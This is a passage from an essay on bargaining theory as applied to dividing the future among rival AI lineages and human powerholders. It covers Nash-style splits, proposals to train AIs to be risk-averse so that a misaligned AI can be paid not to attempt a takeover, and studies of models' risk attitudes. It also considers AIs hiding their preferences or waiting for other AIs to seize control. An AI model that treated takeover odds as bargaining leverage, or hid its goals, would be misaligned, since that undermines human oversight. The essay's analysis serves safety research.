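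To prove this, he chose units so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each side a gain of exactly 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree to a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the original, and the lottery's product would be greater than 1, the supposed maximum. So all the available deals fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the gains never add up to more than 2. In that larger set, the first and third conditions require a gain of 1 for each side. Limiting the parties to the available deals only removes options they would have rejected, so by the fourth condition they should still choose the same deal.

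Nash also assumes that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences. The last assumption is doubtful for AI lineages, which could have good reason to hide what they want. In his basic case, neither party can affect the other without its consent, which isn't true of factions that could start a war. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which the parties can threaten each other.

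Another argument for Nash's rule doesn't rely on these four conditions. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns proposing how to split a prize, which shrinks each time they fail to agree. If it shrinks by 10% each time, the first to propose gets about 53%. If it shrinks by only 1%, the split is almost exactly even, as Nash's rule recommends. Bargaining experiments with real people haven't consistently supported Nash's rule or any of its rivals.

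### A rival rule

The fourth condition is the easiest to doubt. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four conditions leads to a different unique answer. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept.

Suppose two lineages have 100 units of resources to divide and get nothing if they can't agree. Both value every unit equally, so Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both give them 50 each. Then they discover that the second lineage can't use more than 50 units. Nash's rule still gives each of them 50, because the second lineage has lost only outcomes that the rule wouldn't have chosen. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule divides the units in proportion to the most each lineage could get, which is now 100 for the first and 50 for the second, so the first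 gets 67 and the second gets 33. The first lineage could defend this split by arguing that its own prospects are unchanged while its partner's have shrunk, and the second could object that 50 units are as useful to it as they were before.

The choice of bargaining rule hardly matters for the ecologists and welfarists. With odds of 80 to 20, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives the welfarists about 33.5 and the ecologists about 88.8, almost the same as under Nash's rule.

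Giving both sides equal gains would leave the welfarists at about 30.6 and the ecologists at about 90.6. But these figures depend on both sides' scales running from 0 to 100. If the ecologists had scored victory at 1,000, the same number of points would have meant a much smaller gain for them. Someone would first have to decide how many points on one scale equal a point on the other, which looks a lot like a judge's work.

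### Leverage

Power doesn't completely determine the split, because one party may be able to help the other while giving up little itself. Tomasik illustrates this with a faction that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. The paperclip faction has twice as much power, so splitting 120 units of resources in proportion to power gives it 80 and the staple faction 40. Neither gains anything compared with a fight, since both value resources linearly and a two-thirds chance of 120 units is worth the same as 80 for certain.

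Then suppose staples can be designed with room for paperclips inside. The staple faction doesn't care about paperclips, so by default it wouldn't add them. But it can now offer to add them if it gets more than a third of the resources.

Tomasik doesn't calculate the new split, but Nash's rule provides one. Suppose each unit spent on staples can also produce half a unit's worth of paperclips without extra resources. If the staple faction gets S units, its gain is S − 40. The paperclip faction gets 120 − S units directly and S/2 inside the staples, so its gain over 80 is 40 − S/2. The product of the gains is largest when S = 60. The staple faction then gets half the resources, although it has only a third of the power. The paperclip faction gets 60 units of paperclips directly and 30 more inside the staples, for a total of 90, compared with the 80 it started with.

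This leverage depends on being willing to withhold the favour. If the paperclip faction knew that the staple faction would fill its staples anyway, it could expect 80 + 20 = 100 without a deal. The staple faction would then have nothing left to offer in exchange and would stay at 40. A lineage known to be generous could therefore get less from a bargain than one that didn't care about others at all, unless its partner returned the kindness.

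### Three or more parties

When two parties bargain, either can refuse a deal, but neither can make one with anyone else. Adding a third party lets any two make a deal without the other.

Suppose three lineages have 45%, 35% and 20% of the power, and any two of them could defeat the third and take everything, which is worth 100. If they divide it equally, the first two could break away and take 50 each. The third could then offer the second 60 to change sides, keeping 40 for itself. The first lineage, left with nothing, could make the third a better offer. This could go on indefinitely. No matter how the three divide the 100, some pair gets less than 100 between them and could do better by breaking away.

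The Shapley value is one way to choose a division. It gives each party the average of what it adds to an alliance, taken over every order in which the parties could join. In this example, the second lineage to join always turns a losing alliance into a winning one, and each lineage comes second in a third of the orders. All three therefore get 33.3, including the one with 20% of the power, which would get 20 if the split were proportional to power.

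The Shapley value in this form works only if the parties can pass value to one another without losing any. The ecologists and welfarists can't, because a point one side gives up may be worth more or less than a point to the other. For such cases with more than two parties, Tomasik cites a comparison by the game theorist Sergiu Hart of three proposals, each of which has its own conditions and may lead to a different division. Tomasik suggests that one of them might eventually become a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. Until then, each lineage has a reason to argue for whichever rule gives it the most.

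### Why the strong get more

Under any of these rules, a stronger party's partners have to offer it more, because it expects more from a fight. Using Nash's rule and Tomasik's curve, the welfarists' share depends heavily on their chance of winning:

| Welfarists' chance of winning | Welfarists' score without a deal | Ecologists' score without a deal | Welfarists' score with a deal | Ecologists' score with a deal |
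|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 21.9 | 95.2 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 33.3 | 88.9 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 60.8 | 63.1 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 84.8 | 28.1 |

The deal helps the welfarists in every row, and proportionally it helps them most when they are weak. But their share grows with their strength, even though the animals suffer just as much and the welfarists' arguments are just as good in all four cases.

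A bargaining rule can also reward power directly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model a person's uncertainty about which moral theory is right as a bargain between the theories. To give more influence to the theories the person finds more likely, they raise each theory's gain to the power of the person's confidence in it before multiplying the gains. If the ecologists and welfarists used this formula with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the welfarists would get only 26.2 and the ecologists 93.1. This would count the ecologists' strength twice, since the disagreement point already reflects it.

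A good hybrid option can protect the weaker side. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, each theory has a favourite option worth 1 to it and 0 to the other, and a third option is worth 0.7 to both. If both theories get 0 without a deal, the weighted rule selects the third option as long as each theory has a weight of at least 30%, so extra power within that range makes no difference.

Tomasik accepts that compromise follows "might makes right" and sees no way around it. He imagines a farmer named Joe who supports slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. A compromise between Joe and the opponents of slavery would be more than 99% against slavery, because his opponents have nearly all the power. By the same reasoning, if supporters of slavery had nearly all the power, the compromise would be almost entirely in favour of it.

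The parties' power also changes over time, so they may disagree about when to make a deal. Tomasik thinks that the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow a great deal, so he wouldn't want it to accept too little now. He compares it to a startup deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, but by 2012 its market value was lower than that. A lineage that expects to grow has a similar reason to wait, while its rivals have a reason to settle before it grows.

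## When a divided future beats a bet on one winner

A judge could settle which values shape the future by giving everything to the lineage that seems most likely to be right. Without a judge, the lineages could fight until one of them takes everything, or they could agree on a division. A lineage would compare these methods by how much of its own goal it can expect to achieve, while an observer who isn't sure which values are right would compare them by how much real value each is likely to produce, whoever gets the resources.

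### What a share is worth to a lineage

Suppose that controlling all the resources is worth 1 to a lineage, controlling none is worth 0, and controlling a share s is worth s^a. The lineage's returns are linear if a is 1, diminishing if a is below 1, and increasing if a is above 1.

A lineage with a chance p of winning a fight for everything can expect p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p from fighting, whatever its returns are. It should therefore accept a share if s^a is greater than p, which means that s must be greater than p^(1/a). At even odds, this gives:

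| Returns | Value of a half share | Expected value of fighting | Smallest share worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (a = 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Linear (a = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Increasing (a = 2) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 71% |

The differences are larger for weak lineages. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, a lineage should accept anything above 1% of the resources if a is 0.5, but should refuse anything below 32% if a is 2.

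A division can work only if the smallest acceptable shares add up to 100% or less. Two lineages with a = 0.5 need 25% each, which leaves half of the resources to bargain over. Two linear lineages need 50% each, so they gain nothing from dividing unless a fight would do damage or they want different things.

Tomasik's case for compromise in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* resembles the case for insurance. Deep ecologists care most about large animals such as elephants, which a partial victory would already protect. If they gambled on total victory, they would risk losing the elephants for a chance to protect termites too. That loss would matter more to them than the gain, just as losing a house would matter more to a homeowner than saving the premium.

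### Lineages that should refuse

The insurance argument fails for a lineage with increasing returns. Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is all the matter within reach, half of it would make a brain worth (M/2)² = M²/4. A 50% chance of getting all of it has an expected value of M²/2, which is twice as much. The agent should, by its own values, turn down an equal split. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but advises caution about the possibility.

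Rivalry could have the same effect. In their Forethought essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who want more galactic-scale art installations than their cosmic rivals have. If a lineage cares only about being ahead, a 49% share may be worth no more to it than 1%. No division can give both of two such lineages what they want.

Two lineages that refuse to divide the universe could draw lots for all of it instead of fighting. With a = 2, each would need 71% of the resources to give up a 50% chance of getting everything, so they would agree to an equal split only if a fight would destroy more than about 29% of everything. Drawing lots would give each the same chance as a fight and destroy nothing. But the loser would have to accept getting nothing, so this agreement would be much harder to keep than a division.

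A division can still work when one party has increasing returns. At even odds, a lineage with a = 2 needs 71% and a lineage with a = 0.5 needs 25%. Those add up to 96%, which leaves a little room for a deal.

### What an uncertain observer should prefer

An observer puts 60% credence on one value system and 40% on another, and each system has a lineage that pursues it. Under both systems, value is linear in resources, and resources spent on one system produce nothing of value under the other. The observer scores the best possible future as 1, whichever system is right.

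Giving everything to the first lineage has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. An equal split is worth 0.5 for certain, and a fight at even odds also has an expected value of 0.5. Every percentage point of resources moved from the first lineage to the second lowers the expected value by 0.002, so no split does as well as backing the first lineage alone. Diversity alone doesn't raise the expected value. Splitting the future left it unchanged in the earlier example with ten equally likely lineages, and lowers it here because the observer favours one lineage.

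An agreement can do better if it secures more value than a simple split. Suppose it achieves a fraction v₁ of the best possible future on the first view and v₂ on the second. It beats the best guess if:

0.6v₁ + 0.4v₂ > 0.6

In general, take the fraction of value that a compromise secures on each view, multiply it by the observer's confidence in that view, and add up the results. The compromise wins if the total is greater than the observer's confidence in the best guess. This is simple arithmetic, not a result from the literature, but it gives a way to compare the deals described so far:

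| Agreement | Value on the first view | Value on the second view | Expected value | Better than 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, linear returns | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Equal |
| Equal split, diminishing returns (a = 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Society of blissful and wise beings | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Milky Way for common sense, other galaxies for utilitarians | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.99 | Yes |

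A more confident observer should demand more from a deal. Someone who is 75% sure of the first view should back it outright rather than accept a deal worth 0.71 on both views, but should accept one worth 0.8. The Milky Way deal is better than backing one view outright for almost anyone less than 99% sure. This fits Moorhouse and MacAskill's advice to give a small fraction of resources to views that are easy to satisfy. An observer who is 95% confident in total utilitarianism gives up almost nothing by leaving one galaxy in a thousand to common sense.

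The rule assumes that value on one view can be compared with value on another, and that a victory for the first lineage would be worthless if the second view were right. If that victory would instead be 30% as good as one for the second lineage, backing the first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, and Tomasik's compromise no longer beats that bet.

The lineages' relative power matters too, because they won't divide resources according to anyone's moral confidence. Suppose a = 0.5 and the less plausible lineage gets 90% of the resources. The expected value is then 0.6 × √0.1 + 0.4 × √0.9, or about 0.57, which is worse than backing the first lineage. The best division for the observer would give the first lineage about 69% and be worth 0.72, only slightly more than the 0.71 from an equal split. So when returns diminish and power is fairly even, an observer loses little by having no say in the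 division.

Often the observer can't put a favourite in charge, so the realistic alternative to a deal may be a fight. If the odds are even, a compromise only has to be worth more than 0.5.

Variety might also be valuable in itself. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill described a theory he is developing called "the saturation view". On this theory, each further copy of the same type of life adds less value, so the best future contains a rich variety of experiences. Filling every galaxy with one lineage's favourite kind of life would then waste much of the universe, even if that kind were the best. But dividing the universe would help only if the other lineages also created lives worth living.

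### Alternatives to expected value

The method used so far, which philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness, depends heavily on how you compare the theories' scales. If the observer thought that twice as much was at stake on the second view, giving its lineage everything would be worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the observer should back the lineage that is probably wrong. In the extreme, this leads to what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call "fanaticism", in which a theory you find almost certainly false determines your decisions because so much would be at stake if it were true. Suppose you have one-in-a-million confidence in a theory whose stakes are a billion times larger than those of its rivals. Its best option has an expected value of about 1,000, compared with at most 1 for the options that are best under the other theories.

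Following only the theory you find most likely, an approach called "my favourite theory", avoids comparing scales but can mean refusing excellent compromises. Someone who follows the common-sense view would reject the Milky Way deal because it achieves only 99% of the best outcome on that view, even if they had 49% confidence in utilitarianism.

Nick Bostrom and others have suggested imagining a moral parliament, in which delegates for each theory decide together. If each theory gets delegates in proportion to the observer's confidence in it, the first view would have 60 delegates and the second 40. They could agree to the Milky Way deal without deciding how many points on one scale equal a point on the other. But the parliament also needs rules of procedure. If the delegates vote by simple majority, the 60 can outvote the 40 on every question, which gives the same result as "my favourite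 theory". Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a similar problem for real societies, where a majority could ban things that it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the idea more precise by replacing voting with their weighted form of Nash's rule. For the observer's two linear views, assuming that neither gets anything without a deal, it chooses the share s that makes this product as large as possible:

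s^0.6 × (1 − s)^0.4

The answer is s = 0.6, so the first view gets 60% of the resources and the second gets 40%. On the observer's scale, this is worth only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.6 for backing the first lineage. A defender of bargaining could reply that the common scale is itself in doubt. If you multiplied every score on the second view by a billion, the split would still be 60–40, which is why bargaining is less prone to fanaticism.

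The answer depends on whether the theories bargain over one decision at a time or over all of them together, a difficulty Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss. Suppose the first theory places 90% of its value on nearby galaxies and 10% on distant ones, while the second does the reverse. If they bargain over nearby galaxies first and distant ones later, they split each group 60–40 and get 60% and 40% of what they want. If they bargain over both groups at once, each takes the galaxies it prefers and gets 90%. A person can't realistically bargain over every decision of a lifetime at once, but lineages dividing up space might come closer.

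In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively favoured maximising expected choiceworthiness over bargaining. In the version published in 2024, they consider it an open question which is better. The form of maximising expected choiceworthiness they compare with bargaining there uses the structure of each theory's own ranking to set the common scale, as the observer's scale from 0 to 1 does.

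In another approach, each theory owns a share of your resources from the start. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) explores a version in which the shares match your confidence in the theories, whose representatives then bargain. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor torn between two theories that disagree only about whether to give to global health or to the future. If the donor is 60% confident in the theory that favors global health, it seems plausible at first that 60% of their earnings should go to global health charities. The example assumes that neither theory ranks a gamble above a sure donation of the same expected size, which rules out increasing returns. It is less clear why 60% confidence in a theory should entitle it to 60% of the money.

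### Would AI lineages have linear returns?

As most people today get richer, extra resources add much less to their own comfort, which makes compromise easier. But Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons to expect linear values to become more common after advanced AI makes society far richer.

The first concerns how people spend growing wealth. Suppose someone gets 2√x from spending x on comfort and y/100 from spending y on a project with linear returns. The next unit of comfort is worth 1/√x, which falls to 1/100, the same as a unit spent on the project, once x reaches 10,000. Someone with 10,000 to spend should therefore spend all of it on comfort. With 1,000,000, the same person should spend 99% of it on the project.

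The project needn't be good for anyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to their own image. They are also sceptical that wealth makes people generous. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their $16 trillion of wealth would earn at a 5% return.

People who care about the future as much as the present may also save more than others, so their share of the world's wealth could grow. But if the major decisions come early, they may not have time to build up a larger share. Finally, Moorhouse and MacAskill think that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI could make people much more likely to adopt linear views.

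The timing of a bargain could therefore matter a great deal. People who made a deal now might get most of what they want by securing a comfortable life. Once they are very rich, they may care mainly about the project and be much harder to satisfy.

If the correct view is also linear, its supporters would have little to gain from trade and would depend mostly on the resources they started with. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear views as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, about one in 100 people with linear views would be. Assuming equal wealth among people with linear views, those altruists would control only about 1% of the group's resources, even if they all agreed on the correct view.

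These arguments are about people and apply only partly to AI lineages. A lineage that never cared about comfort has no comfortable life to secure first, so it could have linear returns to resources from the beginning. Another could have a goal that needs few resources, such as keeping promises to particular people. Unlike people, AI lineages have developers, who might be able to choose what returns a lineage has.

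### Training AIs to settle for less

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and MacAskill propose that companies train AIs so that extra resources have diminishing value for them, whatever else they care about. If an AI turned out to have bad goals, people could then pay it to cooperate.

Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over. If it values resources linearly, it should reject any deal that gives it less than half of everything. MacAskill told Wiblin that if the world economy is worth about a quadrillion dollars, an AI like this would want $500 trillion.

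Thornley and MacAskill would prefer an AI whose utility from having w dollars is:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The first $100 gives such an AI 63% of its maximum utility, and even the whole universe can't raise its utility above 1. A 50% chance of taking over is therefore worth about 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it x dollars as promised, cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. With future payments discounted by 10% a year, paying the AI about 10 cents a day is worth that much.

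The degree of risk aversion doesn't need to be exact. An AI with a risk aversion of 0.000001 instead of 0.01 would want about $3.94 million, which could still be a bargain for the work of a superintelligence. But an AI that is too risk-averse might steal $10 with near certainty rather than cooperate for a less certain $394. The proposal also fails if an AI is more confident of taking over than of getting paid.

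Thornley and MacAskill warn against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare. An AI extremely averse to bad outcomes might refuse to take an action that would almost certainly improve human lives if the action slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. The AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. They recommend that risk-averse AIs also respect rules, laws and human instructions.

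When lineages bargain with each other, a risk-averse one gets a worse deal. If a lineage with a = 0.5 bargains with a linear one, and each would have an even chance of winning a fight, Nash's rule gives the risk-averse lineage only about 37% of the resources. A developer who expects its lineage to face rivals therefore has a reason not to make it risk-averse unless the other developers do the same.

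Second, a lineage's willingness to settle isn't a measure of how much value the settlement produces. If the correct view is linear, a lineage that holds a risk-averse version of it might happily take $394 and leave the rest of the universe to others, giving up almost everything that matters.

### What today's models do

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured how AI models handle risk. They offered each model a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and looked for the sure amount at which it switched. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, which is clearly risk-averse. GPT-5.1 switched at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral.

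They suspect that newer models are just calculating the expected number of tokens. The early models were closer to risk-neutral when they could see all the sure amounts together or explain their reasoning before answering, and both make the calculation easier. If they are right, the newer models treat twice as many tokens as twice as good, as a lineage with linear returns would treat resources.

But the newer models became more cautious when Mikaelson and colleagues raised the stakes. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the expected payoff for certainty when gambles were worth $10 on average, and about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from roughly zero to 8%. Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the newer models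 may be copying human caution or may have learned it in safety training.

Who receives the tokens can matter too. Claude Opus 5 switched at 7.98 tokens when choosing for a person, 9.10 when choosing for itself and 9.48 when choosing for another AI. GPT-5.6 Sol treated all three the same. So a model's caution on behalf of its users may be a poor guide to how it would bargain for itself. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), all the models chose more cautiously as they judged a situation to be riskier, but some were systematically more cautious than others at the same level of perceived risk.

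Training can make models more risk-averse, but not yet reliably. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it hypothetical choices between modest payments and a less likely but astronomically large prize. The model chose the safer option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% after training with the best methods, a result the researchers call "encouraging but insufficient".

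Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make risk aversion part of a model's character. They wrote first-person statements about having steeply diminishing returns to money and computing power, and trained models to behave as if those statements were always in front of them. Gemma models picked up the character much more readily than Qwen models. But when the researchers changed the question format, the best Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on sample gambles. The largest Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which could make a lineage worse at keeping long agreements.

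In the forum discussion of *Risk averse AIs*, one commenter doubts that training for risk aversion would carry over to a badly misaligned AI. The commenter adds that risk-averse AIs might do nothing, or take deals while waiting for other AIs to seize control, whereas risk-neutral AIs might make early attempts that fail and alert people to the danger.

None of these experiments offered a model real control over anything. Mikaelson and colleagues also point out that their method can't show whether a model prefers the sure amount because it dislikes risk or because it has little use for more of the prize. A model that has no use for extra dollars could still value each additional galaxy.

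## How many lineages a bargain needs

In most of the examples so far, one of the parties held the right values. In a real bargain, every party may be wrong, and then dividing the resources sensibly won't help much. Adding parties makes it more likely that at least one is right. Forethought's essay on moral diversity uses simple models of human powerholders to estimate how many parties are enough.

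### One right party among many

The essay's main model has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse flourishing beings, which the model treats as the correct goal. "Rivals" want the distant galaxies for something incompatible, such as keeping them pristine. "Easygoers" are happy with a good life in the Milky Way and leave the distant galaxies to the others. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources, the future achieves a fraction B/(B + R) of its possible value. With neither type present, it achieves roughly nothing, because nearly all the potential value lies in the distant galaxies.

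Suppose each powerholder independently has a chance p of being a bodhisattva and a chance q of being a rival. A group of N people then contains neither with probability (1 − p − q)^N. If it does contain some, each of them is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so that is also the bodhisattvas' expected share. The essay shows the result as a graph, but its assumptions imply this formula for the expected value:

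p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

If p and q are both 1 in 10,000, then 100 powerholders achieve about 1% of the possible value, 1,000 achieve 9% and 10,000 achieve 43%. Adding more powerholders cannot raise the figure above 50%, because on average the rivals take half of the distant galaxies.

The essay estimates p from three requirements. A bodhisattva needs a strong commitment to doing good with most of their resources (0.1–50% of people), the right way of reflecting (10–50% of those) and the right starting intuitions (1–100% of those). Multiplying the low guesses gives 1 in a million, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 4. Because this range is so wide, each tenfold increase in the group's size helps most for a different plausible value of p. Going from 100 people to 1,000 helps most if p is around 1 in 1,000, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 helps most if it is around 1 in 10,000.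 The essay therefore expects steady gains from each tenfold increase until the group reaches 100,000 to a million people, if rivals are about as rare as bodhisattvas.

This changes completely if rivals are common. If one person in ten is a rival and one in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the ceiling is 0.1%, and a group of about 30 people gets close to it. If there are no easygoers at all, p + q = 1 and the formula gives p for a group of any size. That is why splitting the future among ten competing lineages gained nothing in the earlier example. Diversity helps in this model only because most parties don't want what the bodhisattvas want.

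### Parties who would destroy everything

A larger group is also more likely to include someone terrible. The essay adds "destroyers", any one of whom reduces the value of the future to zero. A destroyer might set off false vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would wreck everything it reached. Or it might care only about expanding through space as fast as possible, and use up the resources everyone else wanted. Destroyers also include extortionists reckless enough to risk destruction, although most extortionists would rather get what they want than carry out the threat.

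If each powerholder has a chance d of being a destroyer, the expected value becomes:

p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N]

The first term in the brackets is the chance that the group has no destroyer. The second removes the cases in which it has no bodhisattva or rival either. With p and q still at 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Powerholders | No destroyers | One person in 100,000 is a destroyer |
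|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | about 0% |

A small group probably has no bodhisattva yet, so a destroyer would have little to ruin and adding a member has almost no downside. Once the group almost certainly has a bodhisattva, another member adds very little but is just as likely to be a destroyer. In this example, the best size is about 15,000 members, which gives a value of 41%. If destroyers are as common as bodhisattvas, the best size falls to about 5,500 and the value to 19%.

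The essay's "wild guess" is that the destroyer rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, and it concludes that having more powerholders helps up to about 10,000. But it argues that anyone is fairly unlikely to be able to destroy so much alone, because the other powerholders could see the danger coming and refuse to let a suspected destroyer leave the solar system without verifiable commitments.

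### Goods that everyone wants a little

If rivals are common, a few bodhisattvas can't do much, but a large group might still cooperate on a moral public good. Such a good needs enough contributors, but unlike a hybrid good, it doesn't have to score highly on anyone's values.

Suppose each party gets 1 from a unit spent on its own favourite project and m from a unit that anyone spends on the shared good. In the essay's notation, a party's utility is x + m × y, where x is its spending on its own project and y is everyone's total spending on the shared good. If all N parties move one unit to the shared good, each loses 1 and gains m × N. The deal is worthwhile if m × N is at least 1, or:

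N ≥ 1/m

Suppose m is 0.05, so everyone cares twenty times as much about their own project as about the shared good. Ten parties should ignore the shared good, because each would give up 1 unit of value from its own project to get 0.5 from the shared one. Twenty parties would break even. If forty parties with 100 units each put everything into the shared good, each gets 4,000 × 0.05 = 200, twice what it would get alone. But a party that kept its own 100 units while the other 39 contributed theirs would get 100 + 195 = 295, so the deal needs some way to stop parties from pulling out.

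Smaller deals can also compete with the big one. In the essay's example, ten people from ten nations each value copies of themselves at 1, their nation's glory at 0.8 and hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, at 0.11. If all ten fund hedonium, each gets 10 × 0.11 = 1.1, which is more than the 1 they would get from copies of themselves. With twenty people, two from each nation, the essay predicts that each pair will prefer to fund its nation's glory. The numbers don't quite support this, because glory would give each person 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, while hedonium would give everyone 20 × 0.11 = 2.2. But if one pair switched to glory while the other eighteen people kept funding hedonium, each member of the pair would get 1.6 + 18 × 0.11 = 3.58. If every pair switched, everyone would get 1.6.

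The essay's guess is that m lies between one in a million and 1, with each power of ten equally likely. On that guess, ten parties have a one-in-six chance of being enough to fund a given shared good, a thousand have an even chance, and a million are always enough.

### Ten thousand to a million

Diversity might also improve the parties' values. A lone dictator surrounded by yes-men and flattering AIs may never hear a serious objection, but a few dozen powerholders with different ideologies can argue with one another as equals. According to the essay, most of this benefit would probably come with the first 10 to 100 powerholders. Champions of rare moral views could keep adding value until there are about 10,000 powerholders. Beyond that, the group would probably include a "superreflector", someone who has AIs build the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones,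 and who would therefore find the champions' insights without them.

The essay estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. It concludes that preventing AI-assisted coups by small groups is more important than preventing a gradual concentration of wealth that still leaves many people with some power.

The range rests on the debatable assumption that the correct morality is linear in resources. Diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for diversity. The models also leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the likelihood that people who seize power are worse than average, and their results are very sensitive to guesses such as the value of p. Given these points, Forethought's best guess is that the ideal number is higher than the models suggest.

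The most doubtful assumption for AI is that the parties differ as much as randomly chosen people do. The essay calls this assumption a major limitation even for humans, because members of a small group that seizes power would probably know each other and think alike.

### How alike today's models are

AI developers are a rough stand-in for lineages. According to *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), the effective number of developers in use on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Five developers with equal shares count as five, but if one has 60% and the other four have 10% each, they count as 2.5.

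The measure corrects for unequal size but not for similar values. As a hedge, ten developers whose models have the same values amount to one party, and so do a million copies of one model, at least until their values drift apart.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from getting a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They used these choices to estimate how much each model valued every outcome. Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge had more similar values, even across model families. The models' political views on 150 US policy proposals were also tightly clustered. The researchers suspect that the cause is pretraining, in which models learn from huge collections of text that largely overlap.

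Some of this convergence may not be real. Mazeika and colleagues also found that weaker models choose less consistently, which would make two models look different even if their underlying values were the same. The test also had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether the models were more alike than people are.

The best-known evidence that models are alike concerns their writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar their answers were by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers from different models were 71–82% similar on average, compared with 10–20% for answers to unrelated requests. Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly compared it to a river or a weaver.

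In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated requests are a poor baseline. Two answers to the same request were still about 70–72% similar when they expressed different ideas, because they shared a topic and style. Some extra similarity remained, since the original study's pairs of answers passed 80% similarity two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. But neither study has a human baseline, and people often compare time to a river too. Even if models do favor the same metaphors, that is weak evidence that they share goals.

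Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, in which each option reflected one of ten basic values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. They counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value. The models' profiles were almost identical, with pairwise correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. Among 47 Americans, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

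Sample size explains part of that contrast. Each person answered only about 110 questions, roughly eleven for each of the ten values, so chance affected their profiles a good deal, while the models answered thousands. Still, the average model's profile correlated 0.99 with the average person's, which suggests that the models are more like ten copies of a typical person than ten different people.

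Two models with the same overall profile can still disagree about particular cases. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a punchy paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. They rated how strongly each of 12 models from four developers favoured each value, and found substantial disagreement in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models tended to put more weight on ethical responsibility, Gemini on emotional depth, and OpenAI's models on efficiency.

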